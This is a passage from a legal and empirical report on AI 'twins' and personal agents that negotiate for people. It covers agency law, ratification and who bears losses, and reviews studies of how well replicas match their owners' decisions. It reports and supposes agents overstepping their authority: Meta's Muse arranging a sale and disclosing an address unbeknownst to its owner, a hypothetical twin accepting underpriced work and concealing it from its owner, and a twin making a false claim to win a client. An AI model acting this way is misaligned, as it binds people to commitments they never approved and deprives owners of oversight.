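Whether reliance is reasonable also doesn't depend only on how many people a twin fools. As people learn that convincing fakes exist, courts may expect them to check before relying on a face, especially when the sum is large. Better twins could then make reliance on resemblance less reasonable. The friends also noticed that the system overused emojis and, in one case, didn't push back when a player called it incompetent, which would be a weakness in a negotiation.

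### How to find out whether labels work

The researchers had to conceal the AI, so their results don't show how labels affect people. An experiment to test this would have people play the client and negotiate with a twin. It would randomly assign them to hear no label, a general one ("I'm an AI twin") or a specific one ("I can't accept work or agree to a price"). In some of the labeled calls, the twin would agree to a price anyway.

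The researchers should afterwards ask people not only whether they noticed the label but also whether they think they have a deal, and with whom. They should then give people a chance to turn down a rival offer or to contact the consultant first. Turning down the offer is the sort of act estoppel requires. Another group should deal with a human assistant who has the same limits, because people may misjudge a human's limits too.

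Judges would still have to decide how much confusion is acceptable. But if most people who heard the specific label waited to hear from the consultant before turning down the rival, a court could fairly expect the client to do the same. If they forgot the label as soon as the twin said yes, stating it at the start of a call would protect neither side well.

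## How closely replicas match the decisions of the people they represent

If the consultant had told the twin to "deal with clients as I would", the twin's implied authority would depend on what it could reasonably infer, so the quality of a twin's inferences matters.

A replica can sound like the person it represents, predict their answers to a questionnaire, or make the commitments they would make. In the Personal Imitation Game, the friends who mistook a system for its author were judging how it sounded. Most research measures how well replicas predict questionnaire answers. A contract depends on commitments, and sounding like someone or predicting their questionnaire answers is weak evidence that a replica would make the same commitments.

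### What 85 percent means

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) built the best-known replicas, described in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and views on society. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer as that person would. They then compared the model's answers with the person's own on the General Social Survey, a widely used questionnaire that covers politics, religion and family.

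The first version of the paper reported that the replicas were 85 percent accurate on the survey. Participants didn't always repeat their answers when they retook the survey two weeks later, so the researchers divided the replicas' accuracy by the participants' own consistency. If people repeat 80 percent of their answers, a score of 85 percent means that the replica matched 0.85 × 80 = 68 percent of their answers and got about a third wrong. IBM's *Meet your AI twin* incorrectly describes the score as about as consistent as the people were with themselves.

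The division is reasonable, because a twin can't be expected to match an answer that the person wouldn't give twice. But it makes weak methods look good. Park and colleagues later revised the paper, using the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, and gave the raw figures. The last column below divides each raw figure by 79.5.

| Method | Answers matched | Share of people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
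| Twin built from demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin built from the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin built from interview and surveys | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Someone who knew nothing about any participant could therefore score 75 percent by always giving the most popular answer. Still, the interview closed almost half the gap between the demographic twin and the person's own consistency. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) calls the study the strongest existing evidence that software can match a particular individual, but cautions that the study measures recorded answers, not whether a twin could pass as the person in conversation.

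### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built twins of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions on topics including personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then invited the same people back for 19 new preregistered studies and gave the twins the same questions. They compared the 1,784 people who took part with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article.

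The average correlation between the twins' answers and the people's was about 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Peng and colleagues compare this to the correlation between height and intelligence.

Another measure of accuracy was how close each answer came to the person's own. The twins averaged 0.748, against 0.734 for a model with no information about the person. A model that had only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and political party, scored 0.746, which is not significantly different from the full twins' score. The extra answers given to the full twins did help to tell people apart, because the demographic model's correlation was lower, at 0.145.

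The researchers identified five distortions:

- *Insufficient individuation.* The twins' answers were closer to those of the generic model than to those of their own people. They also varied less than the people's answers in 154 of the 164 outcomes.
- *Stereotyping.* The twins relied heavily on demographics. Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'* gives the example of answering as an average woman instead of as a particular one.
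- *Representation bias.* Twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics.
- *Ideological bias.* Twins were more likely than their people to believe that others are fair and can be trusted, and more accepting of hiring by algorithm.
- *Hyper-rationality.* Twins knew facts that their people didn't, and they avoided some common errors of judgment.

Switching models didn't help much in this study, though newer models may reduce these problems. The researchers also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the best correlation from any setup was 0.232. They then trained a conventional statistical model on up to 650 other participants' answers to the same question it had to predict, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. This suggests that even 500 of a person's answers leave out much of what determines their next one.

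### How both results can be true

Park's 85 percent and Peng's 0.20 measure different things. Park's figure is the replicas' accuracy as a share of how consistently people repeat their own answers, while Peng's is a correlation that isn't adjusted for that consistency.

Peng's accuracy of 0.748 isn't comparable to Park's raw figures either, because it includes partial credit. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83. Random answers averaged 0.629 on this measure. On Park's survey questions, the twin got credit only for picking the same answer as the person, and random guessing scored 35 percent.

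Park and colleagues had also reported a much higher correlation in their original study, but they calculated it across questions for each person. If nearly everyone favors clean rivers and dislikes parking fees, a twin that gives those answers will correlate well with its person across the two questions, even if it has no information about that person. Peng and colleagues took one question at a time and checked whether the people who gave higher answers had twins that did too. A high correlation on this measure is much harder to get without information about the individual.

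The questions differed as well. Park's interviews covered some of the same topics as the survey. The researchers removed questions that overlapped too closely, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng's studies put people in new situations. A twin probably matches its person best on subjects they have already discussed and worst on kinds of offers they have never received.

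Twins' answers can also correlate well with people's answers even when every answer is wrong. This matters for prices because a client agrees to a specific amount. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 on some scale, while their twins answer 3 and 5. The twins put them in the right order but are wrong about both. Similarly, twins of two consultants might rank their fees correctly and still underquote both by $2,000.

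### Choices with money at stake

Participants in Park's study also played five economic games for real money. In one, a player decides how much to share with a stranger, and in another, whether to cooperate with someone who might not. These choices are closer to commitments than survey answers are, and the interviews didn't help the replicas predict them.

Twins built from interviews and surveys predicted their human counterparts' choices in games with an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Demographic twins had an error of 0.27, a difference that wasn't statistically significant, and predicting the group's average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express but not how they act on them when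 they have something to gain or lose.

In *Words or Deeds*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models predict what people do after saying what they will do. They used records of 42 people who each played a six-round game with five AI agents. Before each round, a player could talk to the agent, and then both chose whether to cooperate. Players had an incentive to promise cooperation and then break their word, and in the rounds analyzed they broke 27.6 percent of their promises to cooperate.

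Eight models predicted the players' choices. Given only the record of earlier choices, they distinguished cooperation from betrayal quite well, and adding the conversation brought no detectable improvement. In rounds where the player had announced a choice, adding the conversation moved average accuracy only from 73 to 74 percent, because accuracy rose from 76 to 95 percent when players kept their word but fell from 65 to 17 percent when they broke it.

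The models gave too much weight to players' statements. When players announced something they had not yet done in that game, they followed through 40 percent of the time, but the models predicted a 69 percent chance.

These models were fairly small, had step-by-step reasoning turned off, and weren't twins. Still, a twin trained on a decade of emails learns mostly from words. The consultant's emails may be full of phrases like "happy to be flexible on price", which people write to keep a conversation friendly, while the invoices record the prices the consultant actually accepted.

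The players' cooperation also varied by agent, from 54.5 percent of rounds with one designed to be extraverted to 70.6 percent with one designed to be agreeable, but the predictions hardly changed. A consultant might likewise give a discount to a pleasant client and refuse it to a rude one, and a twin that has learned only the consultant's average generosity would mispredict both decisions.

### Representing someone without copying them

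A twin needn't copy its person in every respect to represent them well. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a good representative as one that leads to equivalent outcomes. They measure how far a representative falls short of this as

$$\max_{\tau,\,Q}\ \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*,\tau)}\,Q(\omega),\ \ \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde{\pi},\tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)$$

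In the formula, π* is how the real participants behave, and π̃ is how the group behaves when software replaces one or more of them. The procedure τ turns what everybody says into an outcome ω, and Q gives the value of that outcome to each participant. The score is the largest difference, measured by 𝓛, between the average value with the software and the average value without it, across all choices of τ and Q, so a perfect score is zero.

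By this definition, style matters only if it changes the result. A twin represents the consultant perfectly if it takes the same jobs at the same prices, even if it writes stiffly. Flawless mannerisms don't make up for accepting $8,000 instead of $12,000.

Jarrett and colleagues tested whether models could stand in for members of British discussion groups of three to five people. In the original discussions, each person wrote an opinion on a political question, an AI mediator drafted a consensus statement, the participants criticized it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models to write the criticisms in the participants' place. The revised statements scored about as well as the originals, but the scores were another model's estimates of how much each participant would agree. The researchers acknowledge that they still need to ask the participants themselves.

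Replacing one person's criticism also made little difference, probably because the mediator tends to disregard outliers. A poor representative can therefore do little damage in a group, but in a negotiation between two parties, the twin's "yes" may decide the outcome.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes Habermolt, a public website where AI agents represent their users in debates. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. While the user is away, it writes an opinion for them and ranks proposed consensus statements. The site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions when the paper was written.

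Opinions that agents wrote from their notes were more alike than those based on an interview about the topic (average similarity scores of 0.745 versus 0.649). In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words, "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes didn't write more distinctive opinions. This evidence is indirect, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and people may agree with one another. But it fits Peng and colleagues' finding that a twin tends to fall back on the underlying model's default answers.

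Users could correct their agents at any time, and the site sent them a weekly email with an action to review. Only 8 of the 91 users whose agents ran on the site had revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked.

### Agents that traded for their owners

The most realistic experiment so far is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, the company's AI, Claude, interviewed 69 employees for less than ten minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each had a budget of $100. Their AI agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals in the company's chat system without asking the employees for approval. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and exchanged them.

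Participants rated the deals as fair (about 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 favors neither side), and 46 percent said they would pay for a similar service. But they were volunteers at an AI company, so other people might be less forgiving.

Participants' satisfaction is also weak evidence of how well the agents represented them. Anthropic ran three other versions of the market at the same time, for comparison only, and in two of them it secretly gave some people a weaker model. In one case, a seller's broken bicycle went to the same buyer for $65 when the stronger model sold it and $38 when the weaker one did. Participants rated deals by the two models as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had the stronger model in one of these two markets and the weaker one in the other, 11 preferred the weaker model's results.

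One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. Anthropic was struck by how accurately it had modeled his preferences. The purchase did match his taste, but he probably wouldn't have bought a second snowboard himself, so modeling what someone likes isn't enough to predict what they would agree to buy today.

Owners influence how their agents negotiate. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025), in *Agentic Interactions*, had people write instructions for agents that bought and sold for them. The outcomes varied at least as much as when humans negotiated in person, and the differences corresponded to who had written the instructions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) notes that the model was the same for everyone, so it can't explain those differences.

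Variation among the agents may partly reflect how well people write instructions, so it doesn't show that the agents did what their owners would have done. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Agentic interactions* (2025), people differed in "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent so that it pursues their aims. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on prices once the researchers accounted for what sellers had asked for.

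An agent can also do better than its owner by ignoring the owner's habits. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, had 243 people trade colored chips in groups of three. In one game an AI suggested moves, in another it commented on the player's own moves, and in a third players could let it act for them. Only the third significantly increased the groups' total gains. In the others, people changed or ignored the AI's proposals and traded much as they would have without it. Yet 44 percent preferred the AI that suggested moves, and only 19 percent preferred the one that acted for them.

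This supports delegating to AI, but it also shows that an AI can get a good result without representing its user faithfully. The AI that acted alone produced more value because it didn't do what its users would have done. Similarly, $8,000 may be a sensible price if the consultant is short of work this month, but that doesn't show that the consultant would have agreed to it.

### The missing test

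None of these experiments compared a twin's commitments with those its person would make on the same real offers. Park's games come closest because the participants played for money, but the twins' choices were not binding. Project Deal's trades were binding, but it had no version in which the employees bargained for themselves.

Such a test could use freelancers who receive real job offers. For each offer, the freelancer would privately write down whether they accept, decline or ask for more, and how much more. Their twin would decide separately, and a coin toss would determine whose answer went to the client. The freelancer would then have a reason to answer honestly, and the twin's decisions would have consequences. Repeating the test with similar offers a few weeks later would show how consistent the freelancers' own decisions are.

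The researchers should also have a human assistant decide on the same offers, since people misjudge what their employers want too. Comparing the twin with a simple rule, such as accepting any offer above the freelancer's last price, would show whether the twin does better than the rule.

Evaluators should report a replica's wrong acceptances and wrong refusals separately and measure both in dollars. If a freelancer accepts 90 percent of offers, a replica that accepts every offer will match the freelancer's decisions 90 percent of the time, but it will be wrong about every offer the freelancer would refuse.

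### What a twin may reasonably infer

When an owner has given a twin a broad instruction, the evidence affects which of its guesses a court should consider reasonable.

The low correlations alone don't settle this, because a reasonable guess can still be wrong and nobody has tested human assistants on Peng's 19 studies. An assistant who had worked for the consultant for a year might do badly at predicting which news articles the consultant would share but still know the consultant's prices.

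The evidence undermines the idea that a twin's guess is reasonable simply because the twin has so much of its person's data. Hundreds of answers or two hours of conversation didn't help twins predict what people would do with their own money. A twin may also drift toward what a typical person would say, so it is least reliable where its owner is unusual. If the consultant charges more than most, an ordinary-looking $8,000 could be the kind of mistake to expect.

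A court should therefore look at what the twin based its decision on. Recent jobs at a similar price would support its guess much better than friendly emails and a personality profile, even if the twin had done well on surveys. In a dispute over the broad instruction, the consultant's last five invoices would be better evidence than the twin's accuracy score.

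## Approval after the fact, refusal, and who bears the loss

In September 2026, Matt Robb let Meta's personal agent, Muse, handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reports that Muse bargained with a buyer, agreed to a price, shared Robb's address and arranged a pickup, all before Robb realized anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it wasn't clear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions.

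Suppose it had. When the buyer arrives, Robb can hand over the item at the agreed price or send the buyer home. The consultant has the same choice about the $8,000 report.

### How approval works

The Restatement (Third) of Agency covers ratification, or approval after the fact, in sections 4.01 to 4.07. The American Law Institute's *Ninth Circuit Cites Restatement Third Agency* quotes its definition, "the affirmance of a prior act done by another". A person can ratify an act in words, by keeping its benefits, or through any other conduct that others can reasonably take as consent.

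DeMott's *Ratification* describes the doctrine as a compromise between binding the principal only to what they really consented to and protecting the counterparty from being at the principal's mercy in the meantime.

Consent requires knowledge of the material facts. If the consultant hears only that the twin "landed a project" and replies "great", that reply doesn't approve a price of $8,000. The approval must also refer to the particular act. In *Siener v. Zeff*, a 2008 Colorado case, an attorney settled his injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the check and disappeared. The client then recovered $25,000 from a state bar fund for victims of dishonest lawyers. The other side's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this money. The court refused to find ratification without more facts, because nothing the client had signed for the fund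 mentioned approving the settlement.

The principal must also have legal capacity when they ratify, but in the United States they needn't have had it when the agent acted. A consultant who was unconscious while the twin kept taking jobs could approve those jobs after recovering. English law requires capacity at both times.

Other rules protect the counterparty. DeMott compares the power to ratify to an option, because the principal can wait to see how the market moves before deciding. A consultant could spend a week looking for a better job and approve the $8,000 one only if he found nothing. In the United States, Section 4.05 limits this tactic. The client can withdraw any time before the consultant approves, and approval comes too late if circumstances have changed so much that holding her to the deal would be unfair. If the report was about a factory she hoped to buy, and the factory burns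 down on the 10th, the consultant can't ratify on the 12th to collect the fee. English law doesn't let the client withdraw, because a later ratification takes effect from the date of the original deal, before she tried to withdraw.

Under section 4.07, the principal must accept or reject the whole transaction. The consultant can't approve the job and the deadline but change the price to $12,000. A principal who approves a deal also becomes responsible for how the agent got it. If the twin won the client by claiming that the consultant had written six such reports, when the true number is one, a consultant who ratifies the deal is answerable for the false claim. *Authorization By Ratification*, a chapter in an old legal treatise, gives the example of a man who sells and delivers coal in someone else's name without permission, and breaks a window while unloading it. By accepting the price of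 the coal, the supposed principal becomes liable for the window.

### Whether anyone can ratify what software did

The definition refers to an act "done by another". Under section 4.03, that person must have acted, or purported to act, as an agent. The Ninth Circuit applied this section in a case about an unlawful text message advertisement sent by the company AC Referral. The plaintiff claimed that five other businesses had ratified the message. The court held that people can't ratify an act unless the actor was their agent or purported to be.

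Read literally, section 3.05 of the American Law Institute's Restatement rules out twins as agents, because it provides that any *person* may receive power to act for another, and a twin isn't a person. A twin that announces itself as the consultant's representative at least purports to act for somebody, whereas an unlabeled twin purports to be the consultant. The consultant may still be able to ratify what an unlabeled twin does, because the current Restatement allows ratification even when the counterparty didn't know an agent was involved, although English law doesn't.

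On the tool view, the twin's words are already the consultant's own, so there is no other person's act to approve. A supporter of the strict view would say that the twin's "yes" had no effect, so the consultant would need to make a new contract to take the job. Corporate law already has a model for this. A corporation can't ratify contracts that its founders made before it existed, but it can become liable by adopting them.

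Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* applies ratification to AI agents by analogy and warns companies that acts they leave unchallenged may bind them. It also notes that American courts haven't squarely decided how agency doctrines apply to such software.

Under either theory, a consultant who writes "I approve the report for $8,000" will normally owe a report. A new contract needs an offer that is still open, and an offer made in conversation often lapses when the conversation ends. But this client has continued to treat her offer as accepted, so a court could easily find that it remained open. If she had changed her mind the next morning, she could have withdrawn under either theory in the United States, but in England only if the approval counted as a new contract.

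The problem mostly disappears if a firm runs the replica, because the firm is a legal person. If the firm uses a consultant's replica without her permission, she can ratify what it did in her name.

### The consultant objects the same day

Suppose the call takes place on the 5th. The consultant reads the transcript that evening and emails the client to say the twin had no permission to accept work.

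The consultant clearly refused, so there is no ratification. Under agency law the consultant probably owes nothing, unless earlier conduct gave the twin apparent authority. Estoppel is unlikely to help the client unless she turned down another consultant in the few hours before the email arrived.

On the tool view, the email comes too late because the contract formed on the call. The consultant would have to rely on the law of mistake or, in a country that has enacted it, the United Nations rule on unexpected actions.

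If the consultant adds, "I could do it for $12,000," that is a new offer, not partial ratification, and the client can refuse it. The client can also hire somebody else that night, so a consultant who partly wants the job at $8,000 shouldn't refuse it as a bargaining move.

### The consultant says nothing for three weeks

Now suppose the consultant reads the transcript on the 5th, means to deal with it later, and doesn't write to the client until the 26th. By then the client has sent two batches of data and turned away a rival consultant who quoted $9,000.

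Silence alone isn't consent, even from someone who knows all the facts. It can become consent when the principal has reason to know that the other side will take it that way, for example because of their past dealings. Page adds in *What Amounts To Ratification*, part of his treatise on contracts, that acquiescence with full knowledge ratifies a contract if it leads the other party to perform or otherwise change position. The client did both, and the consultant saw the data arrive. The consultant will probably have to write the report for $8,000, with four days left.

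A court that hesitated to call this ratification could reach much the same result under section 4.08, which stops people from denying a ratification they appeared to make if someone relied on it. The client would have to prove her case, which would be hardest in South Africa, where conduct counts as ratification only if it has no other reasonable interpretation.

The result changes if the consultant never learned about the job. This is more likely with a twin than with a human assistant, because the twin may also answer the client's emails. If it thanks her for the data and promises to start on Monday, she won't notice that the consultant hasn't replied. The twin can't ratify its own promise by replying, because the requirement of consent would then be pointless. The client's better argument is estoppel, on the ground that the consultant carelessly left the twin unsupervised for three weeks.

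A suspicious client can try to force an answer, but legal systems disagree about how to treat silence. In Germany, a principal who doesn't reply within two weeks is treated as having refused. An early version of the Principles of European Contract Law, a set of model rules, treated failure to reply as approval, but its drafters later reversed the rule. Refusal seems the better default for twins, since a person who doesn't know about a deal can't be expected to object to it.

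### The consultant banks the deposit

In the last version, the client mails a $2,000 check marked "deposit, report due 30th", and the consultant deposits it.

Keeping a benefit is some of the strongest evidence of consent. Page writes in *Necessity Of Full Knowledge Of Facts* that a principal ratifies a sale by receiving money they had no reason to think came from anything but the sale. The consultant has no other business with this client, and the check describes the job, so the consultant will very likely owe the report and be able to bill only the remaining $6,000.

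The consultant can reasonably deny having approved the job if the client also owed $2,000 on an old invoice and the check had no note. An automatic transfer is also weaker evidence of approval, because the consultant did nothing to accept the money. But once the consultant learns what the money was for, they have to return it promptly. Keeping it while disputing the job is the kind of selective approval that section 4.07 forbids.

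A Guam statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *18 GCA § 20211*, lets people rescind a ratification they made without full knowledge of the material facts. Page thinks this remedy may not work against someone who has already relied on the approval in good faith. The consultant who discovers on the 7th that the deposit came with an $8,000 price should therefore write to the client that day.

### Whether having a log means knowing what is in it

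Muse keeps an audit trail of its actions, according to Gear Live (2026), and a twin that works by video or text will usually leave a transcript. The client might argue that the consultant had the transcript from the first evening and therefore knew about the job.

The argument fails under the Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.7 Ratification*, which requires a "conscious and affirmative decision" to approve, made with full knowledge of the relevant events. A consultant who never opened the transcript has not made that decision.

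However, people can't protect themselves by refusing to look. *Authorization By Ratification* warns against willful ignorance, and courts can treat a principal as having taken the risk of not knowing if the principal saw something that would make a sensible person investigate. A notification reading "New project accepted: $8,000" would be enough to meet that test, even if the consultant swiped it away, but the same words in the middle of a 40-page activity log probably wouldn't be.

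If a court treated the consultant as knowing everything the twin had processed, a consultant who paid no attention for a few days would look like they had approved every promise the twin had made. A court that rejects that result should also refuse to treat the consultant as knowing what is in an unread log, because the log is little more than a written copy of what the twin has processed.

Approval buttons raise a similar difficulty. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives worry that people who have to approve every small action will start approving by reflex. If the consultant taps "approve" on a screen that shows the client, the price and the deadline, a court would probably hold them to it, much as it would someone who signed a contract without reading it. If the screen shows only "Confirm project?", the consultant hasn't learned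 the material facts.

An owner who doesn't know about a deal has a good defense against ratification but a weaker one against estoppel, because the client keeps relying on the deal until the owner finds out. That can take a long time. *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?* (Vogel, 2026) cites a public record of 59 incidents with AI agents since July 2025, which took a median of 70 days to come to light. The owner will often learn of a wrongly accepted job sooner, since the client will eventually ask where the report is, but by then the client may have missed a deadline of her own.

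### The promise that a human agent makes

If the consultant successfully disowns the deal, the client has to find another consultant quickly. Suppose that costs her $11,000.

If a human assistant had accepted the job without permission, she could recover from the assistant. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, someone who claims to act for another person impliedly promises the counterparty that they have the authority to do so, a promise lawyers call the *warranty of authority*. *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, on Garrett Ham's blog, explains that agents are liable even if they didn't know they lacked authority.

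The assistant would owe her $3,000, the difference between the price she was promised and the price she paid. If she had first sued the consultant and lost, she could add the cost of that lawsuit, as English courts have allowed since *Collen v Wright* in 1857. She would get less if the consultant had gone bankrupt and could never have delivered the report. She wouldn't have received the report even if the assistant had had authority, so she may recover only what she spent.

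Nobody gives this warranty in the case of the self-employed consultant's twin, because the twin can't give one and the consultant wasn't claiming to act for anyone else. If a firm runs the twin and the twin promises that an employee will personally write the report, the client has a better argument, because the firm is claiming to speak for her. But the client usually needs the warranty less against the firm than against the consultant, because the firm has assets and is usually liable on other grounds.

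### Who should pay

Rasmusen (2001), in *Agency Law and Contract Formation*, applies the *least-cost-avoider* principle to contracts that agents make without authority. The principle puts a loss on whoever could have prevented it most cheaply.

A represented person who doesn't run the replica should almost never pay for what it does. For example, an actor whose replica orders lunch for a film crew can't see its settings or switch it off. She could plausibly be made to pay only if she keeps a benefit she could have returned, or if she knows that the caterer is relying on her and says nothing.

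The counterparty can often prevent a loss by asking the consultant to confirm the deal, which takes a minute. But she has to suspect a problem first, and Singapore Law Watch notes that routine inquiries into authority would substantially raise the cost of doing business. The counterparty should bear the loss if the twin told her it couldn't accept work and she relied on its "yes" anyway.

Otherwise the operator is the better choice to bear the loss, because the consultant could have labeled the twin, restricted it or read the transcript that evening. A court could order the consultant to pay what the client lost by relying on the deal, without requiring performance of the whole contract. The client gave up a $9,000 quote and now pays $11,000, so she would receive $2,000. This compromise protects an innocent client without forcing the consultant to write a report they never agreed to write.

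Whether the consultant or the provider bears the loss should depend on why the twin overstepped. The consultant should bear it if the setting was careless, and the provider should bear it if the twin failed to follow the setting, since the provider could have fixed that fault for every customer at once.

A consultant who performs the job to avoid losing the client shouldn't lose a claim against the provider by doing so. Section 4.02 has a similar rule for human agents. If an agent lends the principal's money without authority and the borrower goes bankrupt, the principal can file a claim in the bankruptcy and still sue the agent. Filing would normally count as approving the loan, but here the principal is only trying to limit the damage.

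### Terms of service for personal agents

Providers' contracts mostly put these losses on users. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, make users responsible for the actions that its personal agents, called Dots, take and the content the agents share "on your behalf", including messages. Users must also give clear instructions, set appropriate limits, and review what the agents do and send.

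The terms also make users responsible for purchases and require them to monitor their accounts and promptly report any errors to their bank or payment provider. That may well help with a duplicate charge, but a bank can't cancel a promise to write a report.

A user could argue that a purchase outside their instructions wasn't made on their behalf. This would be hard to argue, because the same terms require the user to set the limits and check the results. The terms also govern only the relationship between OpenAI and its user, so they don't give the client a contract with the user. She might still cite the duty to review messages as evidence that the user was careless in not reading the log.

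Even a good claim against the provider may not be worth much. ConductAtlas, an archive of online terms, quotes a clause in OpenAI's general terms that limits the company's liability, as far as the law permits, to $100 or the fees from the past twelve months, whichever is greater. Under that clause, someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240, far less than the consultant's $4,000 shortfall on the report.

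Meta has put more emphasis on approvals and refunds. The Paypers' *Meta launches personal AI agent with Stripe powered checkout* reports that Muse asks the user for approval before it sends a message or completes a purchase. Its purchases go through Link, Stripe's checkout service, whose protections cover lost or damaged goods and include free returns on eligible orders. These protections can help a buyer with an unwanted item, but they wouldn't help Robb, who was selling, or anyone whose agent had sent an embarrassing email.

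Muse launched in Britain on November 24, 2026. *CMA statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) reports that Meta changed its terms to make them fairer after discussions with the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. The CMA expects terms to match the marketing and not to surprise consumers about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Advertising an assistant you can leave alone would fit badly with a contract that requires you to review everything it sends.

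Meta took a harsher approach with its acquisition Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that the new terms make users solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do.

Vogel describes an investor who asked an assistant called Instinct to find open dinner reservations. It booked a table, and he faced a $200 cancellation fee. Vogel wants companies to decide before launch who investigates such mistakes and how users get their money back. For small losses, this seems more useful than a right to go to court, since few people would sue over $200.

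### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 removes one excuse for harm caused by AI. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) mentioned cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm, but the law is broader than those cases. Its definition of AI, in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, covers systems that infer from their input how to produce outputs that can affect physical or virtual environments, which a twin plainly does.

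A California statute bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI, whether as providers or operators, from arguing that it autonomously caused the alleged harm. They can still raise other defenses, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*, 2026). Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026) stress in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* that the statute is narrow and doesn't create strict liability (liability without fault).

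The consultant therefore can't defend against the client's lawsuit by saying that the twin acted on its own, but can still argue that there is no contract because the twin had no authority. AB 316 doesn't seem to affect that argument, which concerns whether a contract exists rather than what caused a harm. If the consultant sues the provider, the provider also can't blame the model's autonomy, but it can blame the consultant's settings and rely on its liability cap. Baker McKenzie accordingly advises companies to document how they divide responsibility for an agent among themselves.

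### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce explains how existing English law is likely to apply to new technology. It published a draft statement on AI harms and invited comments until February 13, 2026. HSF Kramer summarizes the draft.

The taskforce starts from the position that AI isn't a legal person, so only people and companies can be liable for what it does. An employer's *vicarious liability* for an employee's wrongs doesn't extend to software, because that liability requires a wrong by another person. The employer may still be liable if an employee uses the software carelessly.

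The taskforce expects contracts to settle most commercial cases. Where no contract does, the client would have to prove negligence. If her losses are purely financial, this includes showing a special relationship in which the defendant took on responsibility to her. A company that builds a custom twin for a consulting firm is more likely to be liable than one that sells a general model and knows nothing about her. If nobody was careless, the loss normally stays with whoever suffered it. Britain's strict product liability law probably doesn't apply to software sold on its own.

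The taskforce concluded that a court is more likely to attribute an AI's statement to someone who presents the AI as their authorized representative, and a labeled twin fits that description quite well. It also concluded that professionals who fail to oversee an AI system's output are likely to be found negligent, although how much oversight they need depends on the context. The consultant who ignores three weeks of transcripts might therefore not be bound by the contract but still owe damages for negligence.

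### Legal personhood and compulsory insurance

Some people would fill the gap by giving AI systems legal personality, a possibility that the Law Commission of England and Wales raised in a discussion paper. The warranty of authority is a good argument for this. If the twin were a legal person with $20,000 of its own, it could promise the client that it had authority and pay her $3,000 if it didn't, and she wouldn't need to prove anything about the consultant's settings.

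But someone has to provide the $20,000. The consultant would have a strong incentive to put in as little as the law allowed and then direct unhappy clients to the twin. Gervais and Nay call personhood "a blunt instrument".

Shruti Rajagopalan makes a more historical objection in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI*. The law has recognized nonhuman persons, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, for two thousand years, but they have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. An AI agent acts itself but has no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable human is in charge of it. Legal personhood would give a court a defendant to name, but would not by itself provide a representative, money or a way to make the agent stop.

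Rajagopalan distinguishes three kinds of cases: those in which one company builds and runs the agent, those in which the developer and deployer are different but known, and those in which nobody can identify either. She finds that existing liability doctrines all fail in the third. The consultant's twin falls in the second, since the client can identify both the consultant and the provider. Granting the twin legal personhood would add little for the client and might let the consultant and provider avoid liability by blaming it.

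Rajagopalan instead proposes borrowing from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones and trucks. Her scheme has six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's life, and suspension. Financial responsibility is the layer closest to compulsory insurance. The other layers make it workable, because an insurer can't price or investigate an agent that nobody can identify.

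With insurance, the client gets paid even if the consultant is broke and the provider has capped its liability, but the cover would need careful limits. A policy could reasonably cover the $2,000 the client lost by relying on the twin. It shouldn't cover the $4,000 gap between what the twin accepted and what the consultant wanted, because then a consultant could let the twin take every job and claim for each one they regretted. Compulsory cover makes most sense for companies whose agents make thousands of deals a day. For a consultant whose twin is only meant to answer questions and book meetings, the premiums could easily exceed the losses.

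## How to design an authorization scope for a replica

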